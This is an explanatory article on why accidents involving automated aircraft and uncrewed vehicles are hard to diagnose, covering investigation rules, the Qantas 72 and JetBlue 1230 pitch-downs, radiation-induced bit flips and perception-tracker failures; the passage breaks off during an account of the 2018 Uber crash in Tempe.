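# Unexplained accidents in AI-controlled aircraft and ships: why diagnosis is hard and how designers respond by redesign

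## What it means to explain an accident

Automated control systems fly airliners for most of a journey, and they fly drones and steer uncrewed boats with little or no human help. Occasionally one issues a harmful command, such as one that pitches an aircraft down in level flight or turns a boat into the path of another. Accident investigators then reconstruct the event, look for its cause and propose changes. Reconstructing the event is often easier than explaining it, because a flight recorder can show what the machine did from second to second without showing why. After Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 that twice pitched nose-down over the Indian Ocean in 2008, investigators traced false data to one computer but never established what triggered the fault.

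A command that changes the machine's motion, such as a rudder order or a new angle for a control surface, is usually called a "decision", though the word implies no intention here. Explaining a decision means identifying what in the inputs, the software or the hardware produced that command instead of a harmless one.

In its *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation*, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2024), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation, asks investigators to separate how an accident happened from why. They write the history of the flight so that a reader understands how the accident happened, and leave out any discussion of why. They discuss why in a later part of the report, the analysis, where they must connect the established facts to the conclusions without introducing new facts.

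Where software is at work, "why" is still too coarse a question. It helps to ask four:

1. What happened?
2. Which part of the system gave the wrong output?
3. Why did that part give it?
4. Why did the design let that output cause harm?

This ordering is for convenience and is not an official standard. Investigators pursue all four questions at once, but separating them is useful because an investigation can answer some and not others. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) once examined a helicopter that lost engine power and dropped vertically, its body spinning around the main rotor. Fire consumed most of the wreck, and what remained showed no mechanical fault. The weather favoured carburettor ice, which can choke an engine, but the investigators could not show that ice had formed, and they reported the cause of the power loss as undetermined. They still issued a "probable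 cause", the NTSB's term for its formal finding, which was that the pilot had failed to maintain control. No software played a part in this accident, but the same pattern recurs in accidents where it does, and a report can state an official cause while leaving unanswered the question that matters most to the reader.

### How a safety investigation works

ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), an annex to the 1944 convention on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating civil aircraft accidents and incidents. Under these rules, investigations aim only to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Each state must set up an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere.

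The state where the accident happened normally runs the investigation, though it can delegate the job. The states that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft may each send a representative with technical advisers. This right is important when software is involved, because the people who know the code usually work for the manufacturer. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), lays out the timetable. Accidents that attract public attention should get a preliminary factual report within 30 days. The participating states later have 30 days, or 60 on request, to comment on a draft of the final report, and the investigating state should append the comments it rejects. The final report should appear within twelve months if possible. If it doesn't, the investigating state must publish an interim statement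 on each anniversary of the accident.

States may present the conclusions of an accident report as causes, contributing factors or both. ICAO defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. Because the second definition depends on what would have happened otherwise, it can include a missing safeguard as easily as a broken part. In *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), the pilots' federation IFALPA takes the position that the term “causes” should be dropped.

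The rule against blame also affects how investigators word their findings. For an aircraft that overran a wet runway, ICAO prefers "the known and uncorrected lack of runway drainage" to a sentence about the failure of airport management. The preferred wording identifies a problem that somebody can fix. It also suits machines, which cannot be legally at fault.

Under ICAO's manual, investigators should state a cause definitely when they are certain of it and call it "probable" or "likely" when they are reasonably sure. When the evidence falls short of that, they should have "no hesitation" in stating that the causes remain undetermined. They may then describe the most likely scenario, with its qualifier, but should not list possible causes. They should discuss each hypothesis in the analysis, where they test it against the evidence and give their reasons if they reject it.

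NTSB (2025) came close to the limit of this practice with an aeroplane that left a holding pattern and hit the ground. The investigators considered whether the crash was related to an abrupt manoeuvre the aeroplane had made to escape a near-miss. The aeroplane had held its pattern for another eight miles after the manoeuvre, which counted against a connection. They gave the probable cause as an anomaly in the pitch trim of the horizontal stabilizer, the tail surface that balances the nose up or down, but could not identify the anomaly from the available evidence.

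Ships have a parallel system under the International Maritime Organization (IMO), whose Casualty Investigation Code became mandatory on 1 January 2010 under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. IMO's *Proposal for a review of the Casualty Investigation Code* (2024), from a group of member states, notes that the Code also disclaims blame and liability and calls for a consistent method that uncovers causal factors and safety risks. Its terms describe chains of events. IMO's guidelines for investigators give the example of a fire that leads to a loss of propulsion and then to a grounding. An "accident event" is a step in such a chain that investigators judge both inappropriate and significant. A contributing factor is a condition that "may have contributed" to an accident event, so the definition itself allows for doubt.

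Marine accident reports can be slow to appear. *Casualty Investigations* (2026), from the International Union of Marine Insurance (IUMI), warns that safety improvements may come too late, or not at all, without timely and accurate reports. IUMI supports an IMO plan for a public status page on each investigation, with fixed periods for updates. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee has also taken up a review of the Code and its guidelines.

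Uncrewed aircraft are only now coming fully under the aviation rules. From 26 November 2026, ICAO extends Annex 13 to remotely piloted aircraft that hold an airworthiness certificate under its standards or fly under an operator authorisation for international operations. Many small drones have neither. ICAO also defines a remotely piloted aircraft as one that somebody pilots from a remote station, so the extension, read literally, would not cover an aircraft that flew itself with no remote pilot. States may still investigate accidents outside the extension if they expect to learn from them, but the Annex does not require them to.

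### Conventional automation and learned components

The third of the four questions is why a part gave the output it did, and how to answer it depends on how engineers made that part. Conventional automation is control software whose rules engineers wrote. For example, one rule might lower the nose by a certain amount when the airspeed falls below a certain value. Another engineer can read the code, find the rule that applied and ask its author what it was for.

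A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data. They use one when nobody can write down the rule it should follow. For example, no one can list the conditions that a few million pixels must meet to show a distant aircraft, but people can easily collect pictures and label the ones that contain an aircraft. These labelled examples are the training data. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the task as approximating a function *f* that is too complex to program directly. This function maps each input *x* (an image) to its correct output *f(x)* (aircraft or no aircraft). Training uses many pairs of *x* and *f(x)* to find a substitute function that gives nearly the same answers. The pairs can contain small errors, because people mislabel images and instruments give inaccurate readings.

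The substitute is usually a neural network, a large arithmetic formula in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function. A common choice replaces negative results with zero:

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and so are the answers. The training program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers then normally freeze the weights, so on board the network only does arithmetic with them.

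Cima and colleagues write that in machine learning, data and code together determine how a function behaves, whereas code alone used to. An investigator therefore has more possible causes to check. The fault may come from a kind of scene missing from the training images, from wrong labels or from the choice of network. It may also have arisen when engineers moved the trained network to the onboard computer, which usually differs from the one they trained it on.

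In crewed aviation, learned components have so far mainly assisted with flying rather than controlled the aircraft. A joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of autonomous flight software, took as its worked example a visual system that spots nearby aircraft (Cima and colleagues). An earlier project by the same partners used one that guides landings. Daedalean was working with the avionics makers Honeywell and Avidyne on what it called the first machine-learning avionics to reach the market. EASA's first guidance, released for consultation in 2021, covered only systems that assist a human, and the agency's roadmap leaves fully autonomous operation to the last phase. The computers that move the control surfaces of certified airliners still run conventional automation. On drones and uncrewed boats, learned components typically pick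 out people, vehicles or other vessels in camera images, and conventional code turns the result into steering. A craft that the press calls "AI-controlled" therefore nearly always combines learned and conventional components, and investigators have to find out which kind failed before they can choose a method.

### System accidents

Sometimes no single failure explains an accident. The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such cases in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He defined a system accident as one in which several failures, each perhaps minor, interact in a way that nobody anticipated. He argued that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means that the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, which means that one event follows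 another so quickly or so rigidly that nobody has time to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he thought they were almost certain to happen in such systems over decades, however hard everyone tried to be safe.

The explosion aboard Apollo 13 in 1970 fits the description. An oxygen tank would not drain properly after a ground test, so technicians ran its heaters for hours to boil off the contents. Thermostatic switches should have turned the heaters off, but they were built for the spacecraft's 28 volts. The ground supply delivered 65, and the contacts welded shut. The heat ruined the insulation on wires inside the tank, and days later, in flight, a short circuit started a fire there. Officials had reviewed the draining procedure before the flight, but many did not know how long the heaters had run, and anyone who did had good reason to trust the switches.

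Told in that order, the accident looks easier for a careful engineer to catch than it was. The investigator works backwards from the one combination of failures that happened, but the designer has to consider every combination that could happen. A machine with 1,000 parts that can each fail in one way has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and more than 166 million possible triples, even ignoring the order in which they occur. Safety devices add parts and interactions of their own, and on Apollo 13 the presence of a safeguard was a reason not to worry.

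There are serious objections to Perrow's claim that system accidents are inevitable. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that run complex and dangerous systems with very good safety records, and airline flying became several times safer during the decades when cockpits became heavily automated. This evidence is much weaker against the claim that system accidents occur, which is all an investigator needs to accept. In a system accident, the question "which part gave the wrong output?" may have no good answer, because every part did what its specification required. The explanation then has to come from the fourth question, about the design as a whole.

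### Unexplained and unexplainable

An accident is unexplained when nobody has established its cause, and unexplainable only if nobody could, even with complete records and the best methods available. Press accounts tend to describe unexplained accidents as unexplainable, which is a far stronger claim and is not proved by a failed investigation.

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which vanished in March 2014 with 239 people on board, shows the difference. When the investigators published their report in July 2018, the lead investigator, Kok Soo Chon, declined to call it final. According to Malay Mail (2018), his reasons were that nobody had found the victims or most of the wreckage, and that only the wreckage could make an answer conclusive. Simulator trials had indicated that the aircraft was probably under manual control when it turned back. The team lacked the evidence to go further, but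 Kok could say what was missing. The helicopter accident with suspected carburettor ice is similar, because any ice would have melted and fire had destroyed most of the other evidence. In cases like these the records are missing, so the rules on what a vehicle must record determine in advance how much investigators can explain.

Accidents involving learned components can remain unexplained even when the records are complete. Investigators may have the recorded image and every weight in the network, and may reproduce the wrong answer by rerunning the calculation, but still lack a method for finding a reason that a designer could act on. To call such an accident unexplainable is to predict that no better method will arrive, which is hard to defend while researchers are still developing new methods. "Undetermined" in an official report is a more modest claim because it describes only the evidence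 at the time of publication. ICAO's Annex 13 provides for investigators to reopen closed cases.

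## Two airliner upsets with no confirmed trigger

Two Airbus airliners, one in 2008 and one in 2025, pitched nose-down in smooth air at cruising altitude without a pilot's command. Both used conventional flight-control automation with no learned components. Investigators have still not confirmed what triggered either event, although the manufacturers could test the same equipment on the ground. Complexity and ordinary hardware can therefore make an automated system's behavior very hard to explain, even without a neural network.

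### Qantas flight 72

The main record of the first case is *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of an investigation by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) that lasted just over three years. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear weather. At 12:40:26 local time, one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending false values. These units use raw readings from probes and gyroscopes to calculate quantities such as airspeed, altitude and pitch for the aircraft's other computers.

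The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took over. Warnings sounded that the aircraft was about to stall and that it was flying too fast. The captain's speed and altitude displays fluctuated, so he flew by the first officer's, which stayed steady. No message indicated a problem with the flight controls.

At 12:42:27 the nose dropped sharply, reaching 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond. Almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. The aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain brought it back to cruising height. At 12:45:08, while the crew was working through the fault messages, the nose dropped again, this time to 3.5°, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia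 and landed at 13:32.

The flight recorder showed that the flight-control computers had commanded each sudden movement of the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch an aircraft up or down.

### The angle-of-attack algorithm

The angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, so the A330's flight-control computers push the nose down when the angle passes a limit. They need an accurate value to do this safely. Each of the three sensor units supplied a value, and the computers compared these values 25 times a second.

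In a design with three sensors, engineers usually take the middle value, because one wild reading then cannot affect the result. That did not suit the A330's angle-of-attack sensors. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When an aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount, and the middle value will then be wrong too. Airbus therefore had the computers use the average of sensors 1 and 2, and added rules to keep bad values out. In simplified form, the rules were:

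1. If any sensor differed from the middle value by more than a set threshold for over one second, the computers ignored air data from its unit for the rest of the flight.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 crossed the threshold even briefly, the computers stopped using current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took one fresh average of sensors 1 and 2 and used it without comparing the sensors again and without limiting how far the value could jump.
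4. They then returned to the running average, with a limit on how fast it could change.

These rules handled nearly every fault. If a sensor jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, the computers rejected its unit after one second, before the hold ended. A single short spike was over by the end of the hold, as were any further spikes during it.

Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart defeated the rules. The first one started a hold but was too short for the computers to reject the unit. The second was present at the moment the hold ended, when the computers accepted whatever reading they found. Airbus simulated the first pitch-down with the following values:

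| Time from first spike | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | First spike, under 1 s long | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | About 26° |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |
| After 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling steadily towards 2.3° |

The 26° is the average of 50.6° and 2.3°. It set off two protections at once. One guards against a stall and commanded 4° of nose-down elevator. The other counters a tendency of swept-wing aircraft to pitch up at high speed and commanded 6°. The total of 10° matches the elevator movement on the flight recorder. The protections stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's stick had no effect on pitch.

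Airbus engineers first fed the recorded elevator movement into a simulator and found that it fully accounted for the aircraft's motion, which ruled out turbulence. They then fed in the pilots' stick movements and found them too small to account for the elevator movement. This left the spikes as the only remaining explanation to test. The second pitch-down was harder to reproduce and required at least four spikes and two holds. The recorder had kept only a sample of the sensor readings, so the exact timing of the spikes comes from these simulations. The computers' fault messages independently support the result, because they were consistent with how the system should have responded to those commands.

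Airbus had added the 1.2-second hold to fix an earlier problem. The A330 and the related four-engined A340 were first given the smaller A320's algorithm, which had no hold. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, the two right-hand sensors were briefly wrong together, and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm to include the hold. It chose 1.2 seconds as the longest time an aircraft could fly on an old value during a sharp manoeuvre. For the same reason, it made the computers take a fresh reading before starting another hold.

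Airbus assessed the new algorithm's safety and found one way it could cause a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract. Two sensor units would have to send wrong values at the same time, and Airbus put the chance of that at less than one in a billion per flight hour. The engineers had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could cope with the failure of any one unit.

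They had some reason to think so. Airbus knew that spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight. Northrop Grumman, which made the sensor unit, had not listed repeated, unflagged spikes among the ways the unit could fail. Airbus also told the ATSB that testing every combination of inputs to such a complex system was impractical. The accident fits Perrow's idea of a system accident well, because the failures did little harm separately. The same sensor unit on the same aircraft had sent spikes in September 2006, and no pitch-down followed.

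### Where the false data came from

The simulations showed why the flight-control computers reacted to the spikes as they did, but investigators still had to find out why the sensor unit had produced them. One clue was that the spikes were not random. The false angles of attack, for example, took only three different values in the recording.

The sensor unit sends each value as a "word" of 32 binary digits, or bits. Eight bits form a label that identifies the quantity, and up to 19 hold its value. The label determines how much each bit is worth. One bit stands for 32,768 feet in an altitude word and 45° in an angle-of-attack word, and each bit below it is worth half the one before. The aircraft was at 37,000 feet, which is 32,768 + 4,096 + 136. If a computer reads the bits for 32,768 and 4,096 as an angle, it gets 45° + 5.625° = 50.625°, which is exactly the recorded spike. The bits for the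 remaining 136 feet are worth too little as an angle for the recorder to have kept them.

The sensor unit had apparently put altitude data under the wrong label. The evidence was strongest for the Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound), where 88% of the spikes matched the current altitude bit for bit, compared with 28% of the airspeed spikes. Some later angle-of-attack spikes did not match the current altitude, and investigators could not tell whether they were old values left in memory.

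Other details showed roughly where in the unit the mix-up took place. The unit sent out two Mach spikes of 1.016 marked as valid, although its software should have blocked anything above 1. A similar check at the low end of the range worked normally during the landing, so the error had probably entered after the checks. The output hardware then added a parity bit, a final digit that lets a receiver detect data damaged in transmission. The recorders reject any word with a wrong parity bit, but they accepted the false words, so the error had entered before this step. That left the module containing the unit's central processor.

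Northrop Grumman listed 24 ways the unit could mix up its air-data words. Nineteen would have produced different effects, and four were unlikely for other reasons. The remaining one, a fault in the queue of outgoing words, could explain many of the spikes but not some false warnings about heated probes or the errors in the unit's inertial data. The ATSB concluded that the processor module had probably combined values with the wrong labels and that nobody could determine the exact mechanism.

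### The search for a trigger

The fault continued until someone switched the unit off, and the unit worked normally after a restart. This pattern suggested that a single event had triggered the fault. The investigators examined the possible triggers one by one.

The investigators first considered a software bug. A bug should have affected many units, because most ran the same versions of the software. Over 8,000 units of this type existed, yet the investigators knew of only three such failures, two of them in the same unit. Corrupted software was also unlikely, because each unit regularly checked its stored program for changes, and the investigators found the program intact in both affected units.

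A straightforward hardware fault, such as a broken wire, should have shown up on the test bench. Engineers examined the modules under a microscope, shook the unit, took it through 15 hours of temperature cycles and ran it under a heat shroud. They found no relevant fault and could not reproduce the spikes. The tests were also evidence against heat and vibration as triggers, as were the ordinary conditions on all three flights.

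Electromagnetic interference took longer to rule out because of where the failures had happened. All three were within 1,000 kilometres of Learmonth, and a naval station near the town transmits at about one megawatt to reach submarines and ships. The press took an interest in the station, according to *Beast in the machine*, Flight Safety Australia's retrospective on the flight. But the aircraft was 170 kilometres away at the time of the accident, and its equipment was designed to withstand about 25,000 times the current the transmitter would have induced there. The station had used the same frequency for over ten years, and many aircraft with the same sensor unit had passed without trouble in that time. Investigators also flew the aircraft over the transmitter and measured no effect near the sensor units. They checked the cargo, asked passengers about phones and laptops, and measured emissions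 from the aircraft's own systems, but found no source of interference.

The remaining candidate was a particle from space. High-energy particles from outside the solar system, and occasionally from the Sun, strike the upper atmosphere and produce showers of secondary particles, including neutrons. If one of these hits a memory chip, it can leave enough electric charge in a memory cell to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a single event upset, or a bit flip. It is the most common kind of single event effect, which is any effect of one particle on an electronic component.

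Most bit flips do no harm, because the program soon overwrites the wrong value. A flip in the program's instructions, or in an address that tells the program where to look, is more serious. The program may then jump to the wrong place and treat whatever it finds there as valid. The chip is usually undamaged, so a restart clears the error and a later test may find nothing wrong.

A bit flip would fit a fault that appeared once, vanished after a restart and left no trace. The memory in the processor modules of both affected units also lacked error correction, which Northrop Grumman added to a later version of the module. Radiation on the three flights was normal for the area, but even normal radiation could flip a bit. At 40,000 feet and middle latitudes, about 5,600 high-energy neutrons pass through every square centimetre each hour. The ATSB found too little evidence to decide whether radiation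 had been involved.

The Australian investigators left open whether a bit flip caused the accident, but later accounts have overstated their finding in both directions. *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre, reports that they considered a bit flip extremely unlikely. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) uses the flight to show that accidents from bit flips are rare, as if the investigators had established that a bit flip caused this one.

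The investigators made some progress in explaining why these units had failed and others had not. Three data-spike events had occurred in over 128 million hours of unit operation, or about one every 43 million hours. Two of the three occurred in the same unit. If the events had fallen at random among 8,000 equally used units, the chance of any two hitting the same unit would have been only about 1 in 2,700. The other affected unit had a processor module from the neighbouring production batch. The ATSB therefore thought it probable that a slight hardware weakness made a few units susceptible to some rare trigger. It could not count those units because Northrop Grumman's records tracked whole modules and not the chips on them.

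The pitch-down was also rare, occurring once in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Certification rules classed such an event as "hazardous" and allowed up to one per 10 million flight hours, so the aircraft met the standard despite the flaw.

### Two redesigns

Airbus knew what was wrong with its algorithm and corrected it. The revised version still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it drops the 1.2-second hold and adds further checks on the readings. The ATSB records that an interim version was on all of Qantas's A330s by November 2009. Airbus also reviewed how the computers handled other data from the sensor units. It found some weaknesses, none significant, that could matter only if one of the three units was already unavailable.

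This correction works whatever causes the spikes, because it changes how the flight-control computers treat them. The ATSB wrote that passengers could be confident the same type of accident would not happen again. That confidence has to be based on the new algorithm's logic, since the old algorithm had also been used for many years without a pitch-down.

Northrop Grumman did not know how its unit had mixed up the labels, so it could do little to prevent a repeat. Instead, it improved the unit's self-tests. The original tests covered almost every foreseen fault but not this one, and the unit had sent out false air data marked as valid. The better tests don't prevent the failure, but they make the unit more likely to detect it and mark the data as invalid, so that the flight-control computers ignore it.

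Crews got help sooner, when Airbus issued a procedure for dealing with a faulty sensor unit. When another Qantas A330 had the same failure on 27 December 2008, the spikes lasted only 24 seconds before the crew switched off the air-data part of the unit. Qantas later changed to sensor units made by Honeywell, according to Flight Safety Australia. An airline can replace a part that nobody fully understands, but the new part has its own design and failure history.

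### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down in smooth air while cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings as copied by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database. The crew diverted to Tampa. The autopilot stayed engaged, unlike the one on the Qantas flight, and corrected the flight path within about five seconds.

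Suspicion soon fell on an elevator and aileron computer, or ELAC. The A320 has two ELACs, which control its pitch and roll. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, noted in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the pitch-down probably occurred while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. JetBlue's technical staff used the flight data to identify the second ELAC as the cause, so the problem seemed at that stage to be limited to one computer. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported six days after the flight that they had replaced it and the aircraft had returned to service.

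On 28 November, four weeks after the flight, Airbus gave a different explanation in an alert to airlines. The alert, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, described a vulnerability in one type of ELAC, the ELAC B, when it ran software version L104 and was exposed to solar flares. Airbus warned that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. This risk explains why the response was so large even though the aircraft had lost only 100 feet of altitude.

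EASA issued an emergency directive the same day, and the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its own. EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify every affected ELAC before the next flight. The only exception allowed an aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could do the work. In most cases, they reverted the software from L104 to the previous version, L103+. According to Astronomy, Airbus estimated that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 still needed the change. Airlines could move so quickly because the older software had already been in service.

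### The dispute over solar radiation

Airbus told the public that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data that the flight controls needed, but space weather specialists doubted that the Sun was responsible that day. University of Surrey researchers quoted in Astronomy found that the aircraft had met only normal radiation for its altitude and called the solar explanation "somewhat puzzling". Matthew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, agreed that there was no notable space weather, but pointed out that cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive constantly and can also flip bits. SIDC also found no solar proton event in progress and considered a cosmic ray the most plausible cause.

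A strong solar storm on 11 November raised radiation at aviation altitudes to nearly ten times the usual level, but that was twelve days after the JetBlue flight.

How serious the flaw was depends on where the particle came from. Big solar storms are occasional, so a flaw that only they could trigger would rarely matter. If an ordinary cosmic ray was enough, every aircraft with L104 was exposed on every flight. In both cases the particle would only have been the trigger. Aircraft had been flying through cosmic rays for decades, so it is more useful for a designer to ask what had changed in the aircraft.

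*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes how aircraft can limit the effects of a particle hitting a chip. The main protection on airliners is redundancy, in which several channels do the same calculation and outvote one that gives a different answer. Many aircraft also have error-correcting memory, though this does not cover the small stores inside the processor. Programmers can also have the software keep several copies of important values. The landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, which Daniels helped to write, kept three copies of all critical data. If a bit flip corrupted one copy, the program could detect the difference and restore the value from another.

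A new software version can therefore make an aircraft more vulnerable if it adds a function without such protection. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that neither a second channel nor spare copies of the data protected. He presents this as a guess, because Airbus had not published what was wrong. He was also surprised that an upset followed so soon after the software's release, which suggested to him that bit flips are fairly common and that most aircraft software tolerates them.

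The case for a bit flip rests mainly on elimination, because a bit flip seldom leaves evidence that could confirm it later. According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator that includes real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a bit flip caused by radiation. This is useful evidence, but the real cause may not have been among those tested. The Qantas investigators had also judged every other candidate unlikely, and they still declined to name a particle as the trigger.

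Airbus had more reason to act on its suspicion than to call it proven. If L104 was at fault, the rollback to L103+ removed the weakness whether the particle came from the Sun or elsewhere, and waiting could have led to the loss of an aircraft. But the exact flaw remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot check that L103+ is free of it, whereas they can follow the correction to the A330's algorithm.

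The NTSB has been more cautious than Airbus. Its preliminary report of 29 January 2026 describes the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor", attributes that concern to Airbus's assessment, and does not name a trigger. NTSB investigators watched the examination of the ELACs at their maker, Thales, in France. Other components went to their manufacturers for testing. In late August 2026, the copy of the record at NTSB Reports still listed the investigation as ongoing, with no final report. ICAO's twelve-month target for a final report falls on 30 October 2026.

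## Why a learned component's decision is hard to trace

Airbus engineers could follow a false angle-of-attack reading through the A330's algorithm, rule by rule, to the elevators. On a drone or an uncrewed boat, part of the path from sensor to controls usually runs through a neural network. Investigators can often still identify which component gave the wrong output, but explaining why it did is much harder.

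### From sensor to rudder

Suppose an uncrewed boat is approaching a small fishing boat in haze. Its software goes through the same five stages several times a second.

The first stage is the sensors, which turn the scene into numbers. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, compare the usual sensors, all of which have weaknesses. Haze, rain, darkness and glare spoil camera images. Long-range S-band radar works in bad weather, but its range resolution of 10 to 30 metres makes small boats hard to pick out. Lidar uses a laser to measure distances to within about 2 centimetres, but it works only at short range, and reflections from the water disturb it. Ships also report their own positions by radio, but crews can switch the transmitter off and some signals are false.

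The detector, usually the learned component, takes in an image and puts out a list of objects, each with a position, a class such as "boat" and a score. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes the common method, in which a network scores many overlapping regions of the scene and the software keeps only the highest-scoring one where several overlap. The detector can miss a boat, report one that isn't there or put a real one in the wrong place.

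Next, the tracker links detections from successive images, so that ten boxes in ten images become one boat with a speed and a course. It also filters out false alarms by waiting for repeated detections. It can confirm a boat too late, lose it or confuse it with another.

The planner uses the tracked objects and the intended route to choose a path. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) explains that drones running PX4, a popular open-source autopilot, do this in two steps. The autopilot first calculates waypoints as if there were no obstacles. A separate module then moves any waypoint that would take the drone too close to something its camera has detected. If the camera system misses an obstacle, the module leaves the original waypoints unchanged.

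Finally, the controller turns the path into thrust and rudder commands. *Solgenia* (2025), which describes a test vessel for autonomous water taxis, notes that the planner can pass on a path the vessel cannot physically follow, for example when an obstacle suddenly appears close by. The controller then follows the path as closely as it can. An investigator who looked only at this last stage would see that the boat strayed from its path, but not the late detection that caused it.

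When a system is built in stages, each passing its output to the next, investigators can work backwards and look for the first wrong output. Some experimental vehicles instead use a single network to turn camera images directly into steering, so there are no intermediate outputs to check. Karl Iagnemma, who founded a self-driving taxi company, described the result as a "fairly inscrutable function" in MIT Technology Review's 2016 article *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*.

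### How misses pass downstream

A tracker typically confirms an object once the detector has found it in at least *M* of the last *N* images, or frames. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) calls this the standard model and requires detection in three of four frames. Later stages may receive no information about unconfirmed objects. For example, the tracker in the autonomous racing car described in *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) outputs only confirmed objects.

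Take a tracker that needs three detections in five frames. If the detector finds the fishing boat in each frame with probability *p*, and the frames are independent of one another, the chance of confirmation is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Detection rate per frame | Chance of confirmation in five frames |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% |
| 0.7 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 16% |

The rule makes a good detector better and a poor one worse. But the tracker gets new chances as new frames arrive. At ten frames a second, ten seconds contain 20 separate groups of five. If frames were independent, even a detection rate of 0.3 would give about a 97% chance of confirming the boat in at least one group, so a poor detector would mostly delay confirmation.

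Real frames are not independent, because whatever hid the boat in one frame is usually still there in the next. *PEM* (2023), a study of perception errors in self-driving cars, lists distance, size, material and obstruction by other objects among the causes of misses, and these barely change in a tenth of a second. An average detection rate of 0.3 might therefore mean that the detector finds nearly every boat in clear air and none in haze, where more frames of the same kind would not help.

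Motro and Ghosh describe an example from a public set of driving data. A lidar detector lost a car for three frames, probably because the car was distant and black, and black surfaces absorb laser light. The tracker had assigned a 99.9% probability that the car existed. If the detector missed objects independently in 5% of frames, three misses in a row would cut that probability to 11%, and the tracker might well drop the car. If misses tend to persist, the probability falls only to 87.5%. A tracker that assumes misses are independent can therefore drop an object that is still there.

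Assuming that perception errors are independent can make an accident look nearly impossible on paper. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses an object after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of being missed, the chance of missing any given nine frames would be one in a billion, but a single lasting cause can produce all fourteen misses. The average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to safety. In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate above about 75% prevented no further collisions, and a car could avoid a collision even at a low rate if the gaps between detections were short.

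A fatal road accident shows how errors pass down the chain. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car under automated control hit a woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what its software had done. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. After each switch, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It therefore predicted that she would stand still or move along the next lane, and placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, a precaution Uber had built in against false alarms.

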